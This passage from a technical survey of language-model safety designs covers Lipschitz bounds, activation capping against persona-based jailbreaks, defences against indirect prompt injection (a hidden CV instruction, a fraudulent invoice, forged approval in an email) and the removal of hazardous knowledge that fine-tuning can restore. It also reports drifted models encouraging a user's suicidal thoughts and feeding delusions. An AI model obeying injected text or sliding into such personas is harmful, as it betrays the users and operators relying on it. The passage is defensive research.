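can alter the choice, with distances measured in the ordinary Euclidean way. For a margin of 3, this safe distance is 2.1 when $L$ is 1 but only 0.002 when $L$ is 1,024. A low bound is not enough by itself. If the margin is 0.01, even a network with $L = 1$ may reverse its decision after a change of 0.008. Dividing all scores by 1,000 would make $L$ a thousand times smaller, but it would shrink the margin just as much and leave the safe distance the same. The guarantee also covers only stability, so a network that is confidently wrong will stay wrong throughout the safe distance.

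Ordinary transformers have no such bound. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input, so the larger the input, the more sensitive the output can become. Residual connections can also amplify changes, because adding a block's output to its input can double a change even if the block has a bound of 1. Across the 122 blocks of the K2 flagship, a change could grow by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{36}$.

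### Transformers with a built-in bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, redesigned both parts. In a network with $N$ layers, they replaced the usual sum with a weighted average:

$$x \rightarrow \frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,f(x).$$

If $f$ has a bound of 1, so does the average, and the bound does not grow with depth. They also divided attention logits by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$, as in μP. This bounds attention as long as its inputs stay small. They removed normalisation, QK-norm and soft-capping.

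The remaining task was to limit the weight matrices. A matrix can stretch a vector by at most its largest strength (singular value), so this is also its Lipschitz constant. One method, spectral normalisation, divides the whole matrix by that value, which weakens every direction equally. The team's alternative, the spectral soft cap, mainly shrinks the large strengths. After each update, it applies two polynomials to every strength $s$:

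$$s \rightarrow s - \alpha s^3, \qquad \text{then} \quad s \rightarrow s + \alpha s^3.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a strength of 1 falls by 2.7%, while a strength of 0.1 barely changes.

The soft cap works best with the Muon optimizer because the size of Muon's updates is known in advance, so the system can choose an $\alpha$ just large enough to cancel the growth an update might cause. Even ordinary weight decay gives a strict limit with Muon. An update with learning rate $\eta$ adds at most $\eta$ to the largest strength $s$, while decay at rate $\lambda$ removes $\lambda\eta s$. The two balance at $s = 1/\lambda$, so a decay of 0.1 limits the strength to 10. Weight decay does not guarantee such a limit with AdamW. By the test used earlier for weight clipping, the weight limits are a training method, while the new residual connections and attention formula are design measures.

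A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted 60% of tokens correctly in Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, though the researchers warn that the baseline may have been poorly tuned. The results were much worse for transformers with 145 million parameters trained on internet text:

| Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Tokens predicted correctly | Largest activation |
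|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no limit | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8, with the soft cap | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Matching the ordinary model took four times as much training text and a bound of $10^{264}$. At that bound, the safe distance for any realistic margin would be far smaller than the smallest positive number BF16 can represent, so the bound guarantees nothing in practice. It is probably also extremely loose, because the largest activation in a sample of 393,000 tokens was only 160. Even the bound of 10 would guarantee little about changes in wording. The team limited the typical size of each token's starting vector to 1, so swapping one token for another can change that vector by up to 2. The bound would then allow the output scores to shift by up to 20,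 enough to reverse most predictions.

The weight limits did make training more stable. The redesigned model, which had none of the usual normalisation, diverged without them and trained smoothly with them. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) later pursued this benefit in larger models by limiting both the weights and their updates in each part of the network. It reports strictly bounded activations and better results than AdamW and Muon in models including a 1.7-billion-parameter dense transformer and an 8-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Limiting each part this way does not give the whole network a small bound.

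Guarantees of stability under small input changes are more advanced for classifiers. In tests by Newhouse and colleagues, two small image classifiers were equally accurate on unaltered images (about 45%), but one had a sensitivity bound of 15 and the other had a bound of 7,619. Larger image changes were needed to fool the one with the lower bound. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales certified classifiers to a billion parameters and finds that they keep improving with size, whereas earlier designs soon stopped improving. Neither result applies directly to language models, which have to react strongly to some small edits. For example, changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a question about a medicine should change the answer.

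### Keeping a model in its usual role

Engineers can restrict one direction of change that they have linked to bad behaviour, instead of limiting the response to every change. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this for a model's persona, the character it presents in conversation. Even after post-training, a model can play characters other than the helpful assistant, and some conversations lead it to do so.

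The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and Oxford, studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. A second model checked whether the first had really adopted each role. The researchers then averaged the activations in the residual stream for each role and for the model's normal behaviour. The assistant axis is the difference

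$$v = \text{average for the usual assistant} - \text{average over the roles}.$$

A model's position along this axis shows how closely its current activations resemble those of the usual assistant. A very similar direction also explained more of the variation among the roles than any other.

To study drift, the team had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message predicted a model's position well, but not how far it had moved since the previous turn. Models that had moved away from the assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance alone did not determine how harmful the answers were, since the demon role gave more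 harmful answers than the angel role, which lay about equally far from the assistant.

Activation capping stops the drift inside the network. At each chosen layer, it changes a token's activation vector $h$ as follows:

$$h \rightarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $v$ now has length 1 and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position along the axis. Despite the name, the threshold $\tau$ is a minimum. If it is 5 and the current position is 3, the formula adds $2v$ and raises the position to 5. A position of 8 stays as it is. The extra arithmetic is tiny compared with that of a layer.

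Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of positions in their recorded answers and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested the method on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request, and without capping they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. After that cut, roughly 26% to 35% of the attacks would still succeed. The team chose the layers and threshold by their results on these same jailbreaks and tests, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones.

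The researchers then replayed several conversations that had gone wrong, this time with capping. Llama, which had encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. Qwen no longer reinforced a user's delusions about having awakened it.

Capping may have drawbacks that the four capability tests did not detect. None of the tests measured creative writing or legitimate role-play, and requests to write in a particular author's voice also move models away from the assistant persona. The threshold is close to the assistant's average position, so capping probably also alters many ordinary responses slightly.

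The formula guarantees only that the position along one axis does not fall below $\tau$ at the capped layers. Activations can still change in every other direction, and those changes can affect later layers. If a model's scores for agreeing and refusing are nearly equal, a small change that the cap permits can reverse the decision. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single direction captures the whole persona, and they tested no frontier models, mixtures of experts or models with reasoning switched on.

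*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), a follow-up study on Qwen 3 32B, reports that capping thresholds calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a language's normal position is well above the English threshold, the model can drift a long way before capping has any effect, and if it is below, capping changes even normal responses. Developers would therefore have to calibrate and test the method separately for each language.

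## Separating instructions from data

Activation capping can keep a model in its assistant role, but a helpful assistant can still follow instructions from the wrong source. Many applications combine an operator's instructions, a user's request and outside text, such as a web page or an email, into one sequence of tokens. A command hidden in the outside text can change what the model does. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes an example in which a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the system to approve the CV, and the model treats it as the recruiter's instruction (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, 2025).

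Standard transformers fail to separate instructions from data starting at the embedding table, which gives a word the same vector in an operator's instructions as in a stranger's email. Developers mark the boundaries with special tokens, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that because only a few tokens carry this information, its influence may fade over a long document, and that attackers who learn the markers can exploit them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that when a passage's markers conflict with its writing style, the style has more influence on how the network represents the speaker. Outside text written in the style of a trusted source can therefore gain that source's influence.

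### The comparison with ordinary software

Conventional software has had the same fault. Carelessly written programs pasted text from web forms straight into database commands, so an attacker could type a command into the form and the database would run it. A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command separate from the text, which the database can then store or compare but never execute. Most machines also keep programs and data in the same memory, and attackers learned to write data that the machine would run as a program. Processor makers responded by adding a setting that marks areas of memory as non-executable.

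Prompt injection differs from SQL injection because a language model has to interpret the text it is given, while a database can store text without interpreting it. A summary, for example, depends on what the document says. The model also has no separate operation for executing a command. As David C argues, it only predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection.

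Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put part of this argument into mathematics. Suppose an ideal detector sees one vector from inside the network and has to decide whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of text never produce the same vector and 0 if their vectors follow the same distribution. With a TV of 0.98, the detector is wrong 1% of the time. The embeddings in a standard transformer certainly overlap, because instructions and data share many words. For deeper layers, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it. They conclude that perfect prevention is impossible in networks that do not enforce a separation, which leaves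 room for designs that do.

### Marking the source of every token

Segment embeddings, which Wu and colleagues developed at Princeton and Zoom, label each token by its source. The application assigns a number $h$ to each token, for example 0 for the operator, 1 for the user, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. The network adds a learned vector for that source to the token's usual embedding:

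$$e = E_{\text{token}}[x] + E_{\text{source}}[h].$$

With four sources and the K2 flagship's width of 6,144, this would add only 24,576 parameters. Every token would carry the label, and an attacker could not change it by writing different text.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-13B with and without segment embeddings, then tried to make each version print a particular word by hiding commands in the data. They trained some versions only on ordinary examples and others also on examples of attacks with correct responses. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

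| Training examples | Position of the attack | Boundary tokens | Segment embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | End of the data | 49% | 34% |
| Ordinary | Beginning and end | 49% | 39% |
| Including attacks | End of the data | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Including attacks | Beginning and end | 17% | 10% |

Training on attacks helped much more than segment embeddings, but combining the two worked best. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, changed by less than 2 points. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

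Later versions add detail to the labels. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) gives each source a second learned vector. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines segment embeddings in an 8-billion-parameter model with training on five levels of authority.

### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, replaced the learned vector with a fixed rotation. Their design leaves instruction tokens alone and turns the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. In two dimensions, a word with the embedding $(3, 1)$ becomes

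$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector keeps its length, $\sqrt{10}$, but is now at a right angle to the original, since $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 3 = 0$. A second word at $(2, 2)$ moves to $(-2, 2)$, and the distance between the two words is still $\sqrt{2}$. The rotation therefore preserves the relations between data words, which probably makes the rotation easier to add to a model that has already learned them.

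A real embedding has thousands of numbers, so ASIDE rotates them in pairs:

$$(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \ldots) \rightarrow (-x_2, x_1, -x_4, x_3, \ldots).$$

The rotation adds no parameters and only requires swapping numbers and changing signs. The model then needs fine-tuning to learn what it means. Zverev and colleagues used about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, none of them attacks. Of the eight angles they tried on Qwen 3 8B, 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

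*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) defines a separation score for measuring how well a model distinguishes the two. The tester takes a simple, unrelated request with a recognisable answer (a probe) and places it once in the instructions and once in the data. The score is based on the probes the model answers in the instructions, and is the share of those that it ignores in the data. If a model answers 800 probes in the instructions and 200 of those in the data, it scores 75%.

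Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It raised the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary versions of the models with boundary tokens and an explanatory prompt. For Qwen 3 8B, the score rose from 45.3% to 71.4%. The next table shows the change from the ordinary version to ASIDE. The first two columns of figures give the success rates of two kinds of injection, and utility is the share of probes that the model answers as instructions.

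| Model | Commands in emails, web pages and tables | Commands to print a set word | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0% → 4.8% | 44.3% → 43.7% | 38.8% → 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8% → 3.0% | 45.3% → 31.4% | 60.3% → 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% → 4.1% | 43.3% → 41.3% | 70.3% → 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.3% → 14.5% | 60.3% → 34.7% | 71.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10.2% → 2.8% | 47.0% → 8.1% | 58.9% → 66.3% |
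| Mistral 7B | 11.1% → 0.5% | 33.4% → 9.6% | 45.0% → 25.3% |

ASIDE reduced the first kind of injection in every model, but two of the Llama models hardly improved on the second. How much Qwen 3 improved is uncertain because the ordinary version's success rate varied widely between runs. Mistral had the largest gain in separation but lost almost half its utility, so its separation score is based on only about a quarter of the probes. Zverev and colleagues suspect a flaw in the utility measure because Mistral's AlpacaEval score rose slightly.

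Further tests suggest that the rotation itself provides the protection. When the team gave the injected tokens unrotated embeddings in a trained ASIDE model, the model followed almost twice as many injections. A simple classifier could also identify the source of every token from the embeddings alone. It did equally well with segment embeddings, but in later layers its accuracy with them fell to about the level for an ordinary model, while ASIDE kept more of the distinction. A model can still follow commands that its embeddings identify as data, as Llama 3.1 8B did with 41% of the commands to print a set word.

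Zverev and colleagues found no consistent benefit from segment embeddings. On Llama 2 13B, attacks of the second kind succeeded 44% of the time with the embeddings and 45% without them, whereas Wu and colleagues had found a clear improvement on the same model. The explanatory prompt in the ordinary version may account for some of the difference.

### Blocking attention to untrusted text

A stronger design uses the labels inside attention. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, combined source embeddings with a learned adjustment to each attention logit:

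$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_{r_i, r_j}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the source of the attending token and $r_j$ is the source of the token it attends to. The adjustment starts at zero, except when a token from the user or the model attends to untrusted text. In that case it starts strongly negative, so softmax gives the untrusted text almost no weight.

In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at most 0.03% of attacks from unfamiliar datasets succeeded, compared with up to 17.8% after the same training without the new parts. Two attacks that used full knowledge of Llama 3 8B's weights succeeded 1.4% and 1.6% of the time, compared with 3.2% and 19.7% after the training alone.

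These tests gave the defence an unrealistic advantage because only the injected words were labelled as untrusted. An application that could identify those words could simply delete them. In practice, it would usually have to label the whole web page or email as untrusted, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design would then suppress the legitimate content too. The test of ASIDE was harder and more useful because the models had to work with the data while ignoring commands in it.

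### Training a standard model to rank its sources

Developers can also train a model to prioritise instructions by source, without changing its architecture. This is called a learned instruction hierarchy. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between system, developer, user and tool instructions, generating new attacks during training. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, with little loss of capability. *RAISED* (2026) tested another trained defence on models with 12, 27 and 30 billion parameters and very different architectures. The tests of segment embeddings, ASIDE and attention blocking used models with at most 13 billion parameters, less than 4% of the K2 flagship's size.

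Learned rankings become less reliable when there are many levels of authority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 leading models, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels.

Fixed attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly revise injections according to whether they worked. One filter that had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini then let 28% through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that two earlier defences that relied on training gave essentially no protection against adaptive attackers, and recommended generating attacks during training instead of using a fixed set. In *SecPO* (2026), two attacks that used the model's weights succeeded 5.8% and 10.6% of the time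 against the standard Llama 3.1 8B after adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues reported lower rates, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

The evidence supports using design measures together with training, not instead of it. Both ASIDE and segment embeddings have reduced successful injections in small models that otherwise had the same training. But Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE only on fixed attacks and single exchanges, so how well it protects against an adaptive attacker is unknown.

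### When data legitimately contains instructions

A user may ask a model to complete the tasks on a to-do list. If the application labels the list as data, a model that strictly separates instructions from data will not do the tasks. Labeling the list as instructions avoids this problem but lets anyone who can edit the list control the model. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when users left the choice of action to outside content, as in this example. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) describes models also following harmless text in their data, such as stray to-do notes and formatting hints, and reports that larger models are less robust to such distractions.

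In other cases, the model needs a fact it can't check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email whose sender requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. A model that ignores the claim will block genuine refunds, while one that accepts it will also pay fraudulent ones. They argue informally that no fixed rule can stop all such attacks without also blocking some legitimate requests.

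They also compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign-70B, a version trained to resist injections. When the user had asked only for a summary, neither model should have replied to an email. Llama replied anyway in 54% of cases where the email claimed authority, and SecAlign in 88%. Both models resisted every injection in a separate set of emails, but SecAlign reported only 55% of them as suspicious, while Llama reported 90%. SecAlign relies on training, so these figures do not measure ASIDE, but a design with the same two labels would still need a way to tell which requests in the data are legitimate.

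Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop false data from causing harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt the details of an action without containing any instruction. For example, a model might correctly follow a user's order to pay an invoice but send the money to a fraudulent account number printed on the invoice. David C therefore recommends ordinary software limits on what a model can do while it handles untrusted text.

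## Making capabilities removable and computations readable

Software limits can block some of a model's actions, but they don't change the knowledge stored in the model. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without those limits. A developer may therefore want to delete dangerous knowledge, such as detailed virology, before release. Overseers may also want to trace how a model reaches an answer, but ordinary training makes both tasks hard.

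### Why skills are hard to isolate

In ordinary training, a passage of text can change almost every weight that helped to predict it, and the loss does not reward the network for keeping subjects separate. Harmless and dangerous uses of a subject also share most of their vocabulary. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), models therefore represent both uses similarly in their early and middle layers and separate them mainly in deeper layers.

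Networks also seem to store more concepts than they have neurons (the elements of the feed-forward block's middle vector). The superposition hypothesis explains this by overlapping patterns. Two neurons can hold three concepts, for example, if only one concept is active at a time:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

Each pattern scores 1 against itself and −0.5 against the other two, so the network can tell them apart. But neither neuron represents B alone. Deleting the second neuron to remove B makes B and C identical, so the network loses C as well.

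Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured this kind of mixing in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small language model in which only a few neurons could be active at once, so that most neurons took on a recognisable meaning. When they compressed its feed-forward computation into an ordinary dense form, each dense neuron combined about 150 of the original ones.

### Choosing which weights learn what

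Gradient routing tries to prevent the mixing by deciding in advance which weights learn from which text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. In simplified form, the update to the weights $\theta$ after a piece of text $z$ becomes

$$\theta \rightarrow \theta - \eta\, m(z) \odot \nabla L(z),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient. The mask $m(z)$ is 1 for weights that may learn from this text and 0 for the rest. After training, the developer deletes the weights that learned the unwanted subject.

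The largest early test used a model with 700 million parameters. The team chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", and directed what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). A short round of fine-tuning reversed most of the increase on general text. After the team then retrained the model on two virology examples, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on general text.

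Selective gradient masking is a later version, developed largely at Anthropic. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. The original method blocked gradients at the activations, which also disturbed the learning signal reaching earlier layers and let some unwanted updates through. The new version computes all gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the update.

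| Label of the text | Reserved weights while the model predicts | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | On | Reserved weights only |
| Other subjects | Off | All other weights |
| Uncertain | On | All weights |

Switching the reserved weights off for some ordinary text teaches the rest of the network to work without them. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The masking is a training method, but reserving and then removing part of the network changes the model's structure.

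Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They compared masking with two data filters, one that dropped biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general ability, the masked model performed worse on biology than either filtered model. Training it took 5% to 6% more compute than ordinary training to the same general loss.

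The team then trained each model on biology again until it matched an ordinary model. The masked model and the strictly filtered one each took 350 updates, which used about two thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained. The other filtered model took 325. A model treated with RMU, a popular unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on chosen topics, took only 50. The masked model apparently had to relearn much of the subject, while RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge.

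### Text with missing labels

No classifier finds every dangerous passage, so a model trained on filtered text still learns from the passages that the filter misses. With gradient routing, the reserved weights often take up the knowledge in those missed passages, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once these weights have learned useful patterns from labelled text, they also help to predict similar unlabelled text. That leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less of the subject.

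In one demonstration, the researchers confined what a model learned from the word "California" to a single element of the residual stream. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same element, although nobody had labelled them.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much still leaks. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabelled text contained 144 million tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but that range is very small.

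### Removable parts in larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to 5 billion parameters. Their design, GRAM, adds small modules beside the feed-forward block in every layer, one for each restricted subject. The output for an input $h$ is

$$E_{\text{core}}(h) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Virology text always updates the virology module, but in the main tests it updated the rest of the network only half the time. A developer can give a vetted laboratory the model with this module and everyone else the model without it. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run.

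The team scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. In 800-million-parameter models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, GRAM performed about as well as five separately filtered models and used a fifth of the total training compute. When the team labelled only half the data, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, where a lower score means more complete removal, while filtering scored 0.85. GRAM's score was still well above zero, probably because much of what helps a model predict virology text is general English.

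As GRAM models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, they fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subjects but stayed close in general ability. The team ran the two largest sizes only once and did not test whether the separation persists after post-training. The K2 flagship is 75 times the size of the largest GRAM model.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts in three mixture-of-experts models that had already been trained, including the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. In each layer, its method, REX, copies the eight experts with the strongest routing preference for hazardous text over general text. Further training on hazardous text updates only these copies, while general text is not routed to them and does not update them. The developer then deletes the copies and applies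 a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with life-science material taken out.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
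| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Copies deleted, RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU, fine-tuning with copies attached, then deletion | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Deletion alone left much of the knowledge in the model, because attention and other shared parts also held some of it. But the copies did store knowledge of the subject, since reattaching them to the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%.

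Jin and colleagues emphasise the good results from fine-tuning with the copies attached, which lets the copies absorb relevant updates before deletion. Only the developer can do this, because the public version doesn't include the copies, so the scores of 56% to 65% are a better guide to what happens after release. These scores are still well below those for RMU alone, but a determined attacker would also fine-tune on biology text. REX therefore slows the return of the knowledge but does not prevent it.

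### Filtering the training data

The simplest alternative is to keep dangerous text out of the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove the model's knowledge of it while preserving its knowledge of biology. They trained a classifier to find individual medical tokens, then replaced those tokens, rather than dropping whole documents, with a placeholder that the model was not trained to predict.

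The effect grew with scale. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. Its biology score fell slightly, but its scores in other subjects did not. It needed 13 times as many tokens to relearn medicine as a model treated with RMU. It was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, perhaps because it could recognise material it had never learned.

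These results make token filtering a strong alternative to gradient routing. Shilov et al. and Roland et al. compared their methods only with filters that removed whole articles or datasets, so the methods' advantage might be smaller against a finer filter.

The main dispute is about labels. Shilov and colleagues cite a biology filter that caught 98% of hazardous documents, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work if developers let it remove more text and use more compute for training. Gradient routing avoids some of this loss of harmless data because the model still learns from everything. It also produces a full and a restricted version of the model in one run, which filtering can't do. A developer who needs only the restricted version and has a good classifier has less reason to change the architecture.

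### When skills depend on each other

Critics object that dangerous and useful skills overlap too much to separate. Knowledge of how a virus spreads, for example, helps both vaccine researchers and attackers. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves a version of this objection for image generators:

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how entangled the unwanted concept is with its neighbours, and $L$ is a positive constant. If $\kappa$ is above zero, no unlearning method can achieve both perfect erasure ($\varepsilon = 0$) and perfect preservation of the neighbours ($\gamma = 0$).

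The language-model results show the same conflict. REX lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 4 to 6 points. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss. After the removal, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on those subjects and 83.2% on the rest.

Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a skill may necessarily harm the skills entangled with it, and argue only that gradient routing can reduce the damage. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) supports the idea that a model's structure affects the amount of damage. For the same amount of forgetting, the most entangled model in its tests lost about four times as much useful ability as the least entangled ones under two unlearning methods, and 1.3 times as much under a third. The experiments varied entanglement by changing the training procedure,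 which may have altered other properties too. Removable modules also allow a compromise in which the public version loses the overlapping knowledge but approved users keep it.

This reply doesn't help with skills that have no clear source in the data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that a general ability such as detecting edges in images may come from many different examples, so there is no natural subset to remove. Persuasion and long-term planning probably have the same problem.

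Routing can sometimes isolate a behaviour instead of a subject, if people can label some instances of it. Cloud and colleagues trained a simple agent to reach two kinds of square on a five-by-five grid, with a separate expert for each kind. With labels on only 5% of squares, the expert for the desired kind did about as well as other methods with six times as many labels. This task is far simpler than those language models perform. Even complete removal would not stop a user from putting the missing information in the prompt.

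### Forcing most weights to zero

Confining a subject to certain weights doesn't explain how those weights work. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the computation readable. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections for a researcher to follow.

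Training starts with a dense network. After every update, the training procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually lowers the share it keeps, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. It also limits activations so that about one in four is nonzero. The zeros remain in the finished network, so weight sparsity is a design measure.

To find out how a model performs a task, the researchers search for its circuit, the smallest set of parts that can do the task alone. They freeze every other part at its average activation. One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and individual elements of the vectors that blocks read and write) and 9 connections, and works as follows:

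1. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second one's as its value.
3. The last token in the string has a constant positive query, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

If the opening mark has an attention logit of 8 and nine other tokens have logits of 0, the opening mark gets 99.7% of the attention. The sign of its type signal therefore determines which mark the model writes.

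Gao and colleagues checked that the circuit was enough for the task and that deleting it badly hurt performance. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The task uses nine of those connections, and some of these components respond to other things in other text.

Another circuit helped the team predict a failure. A model determined whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute this average, and the model did make mistakes on long ones. Ordinary dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. This is good evidence that the explanation was at least partly correct, and that studying a readable model can reveal weaknesses in an unreadable one.

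### What readability costs

Across 20 simple coding tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pre-training loss. Setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and the model more capable, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* also describes.

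A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run, because processors work fastest on full matrices and gain little from scattered zeros. At that rate, matching the K2 flagship would take between $2 \times 10^{26}$ and $2 \times 10^{27}$ operations. Gao and colleagues think such sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability.

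Progress since then has been modest. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights have an understandable role on their own, a far larger share than in dense models. But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

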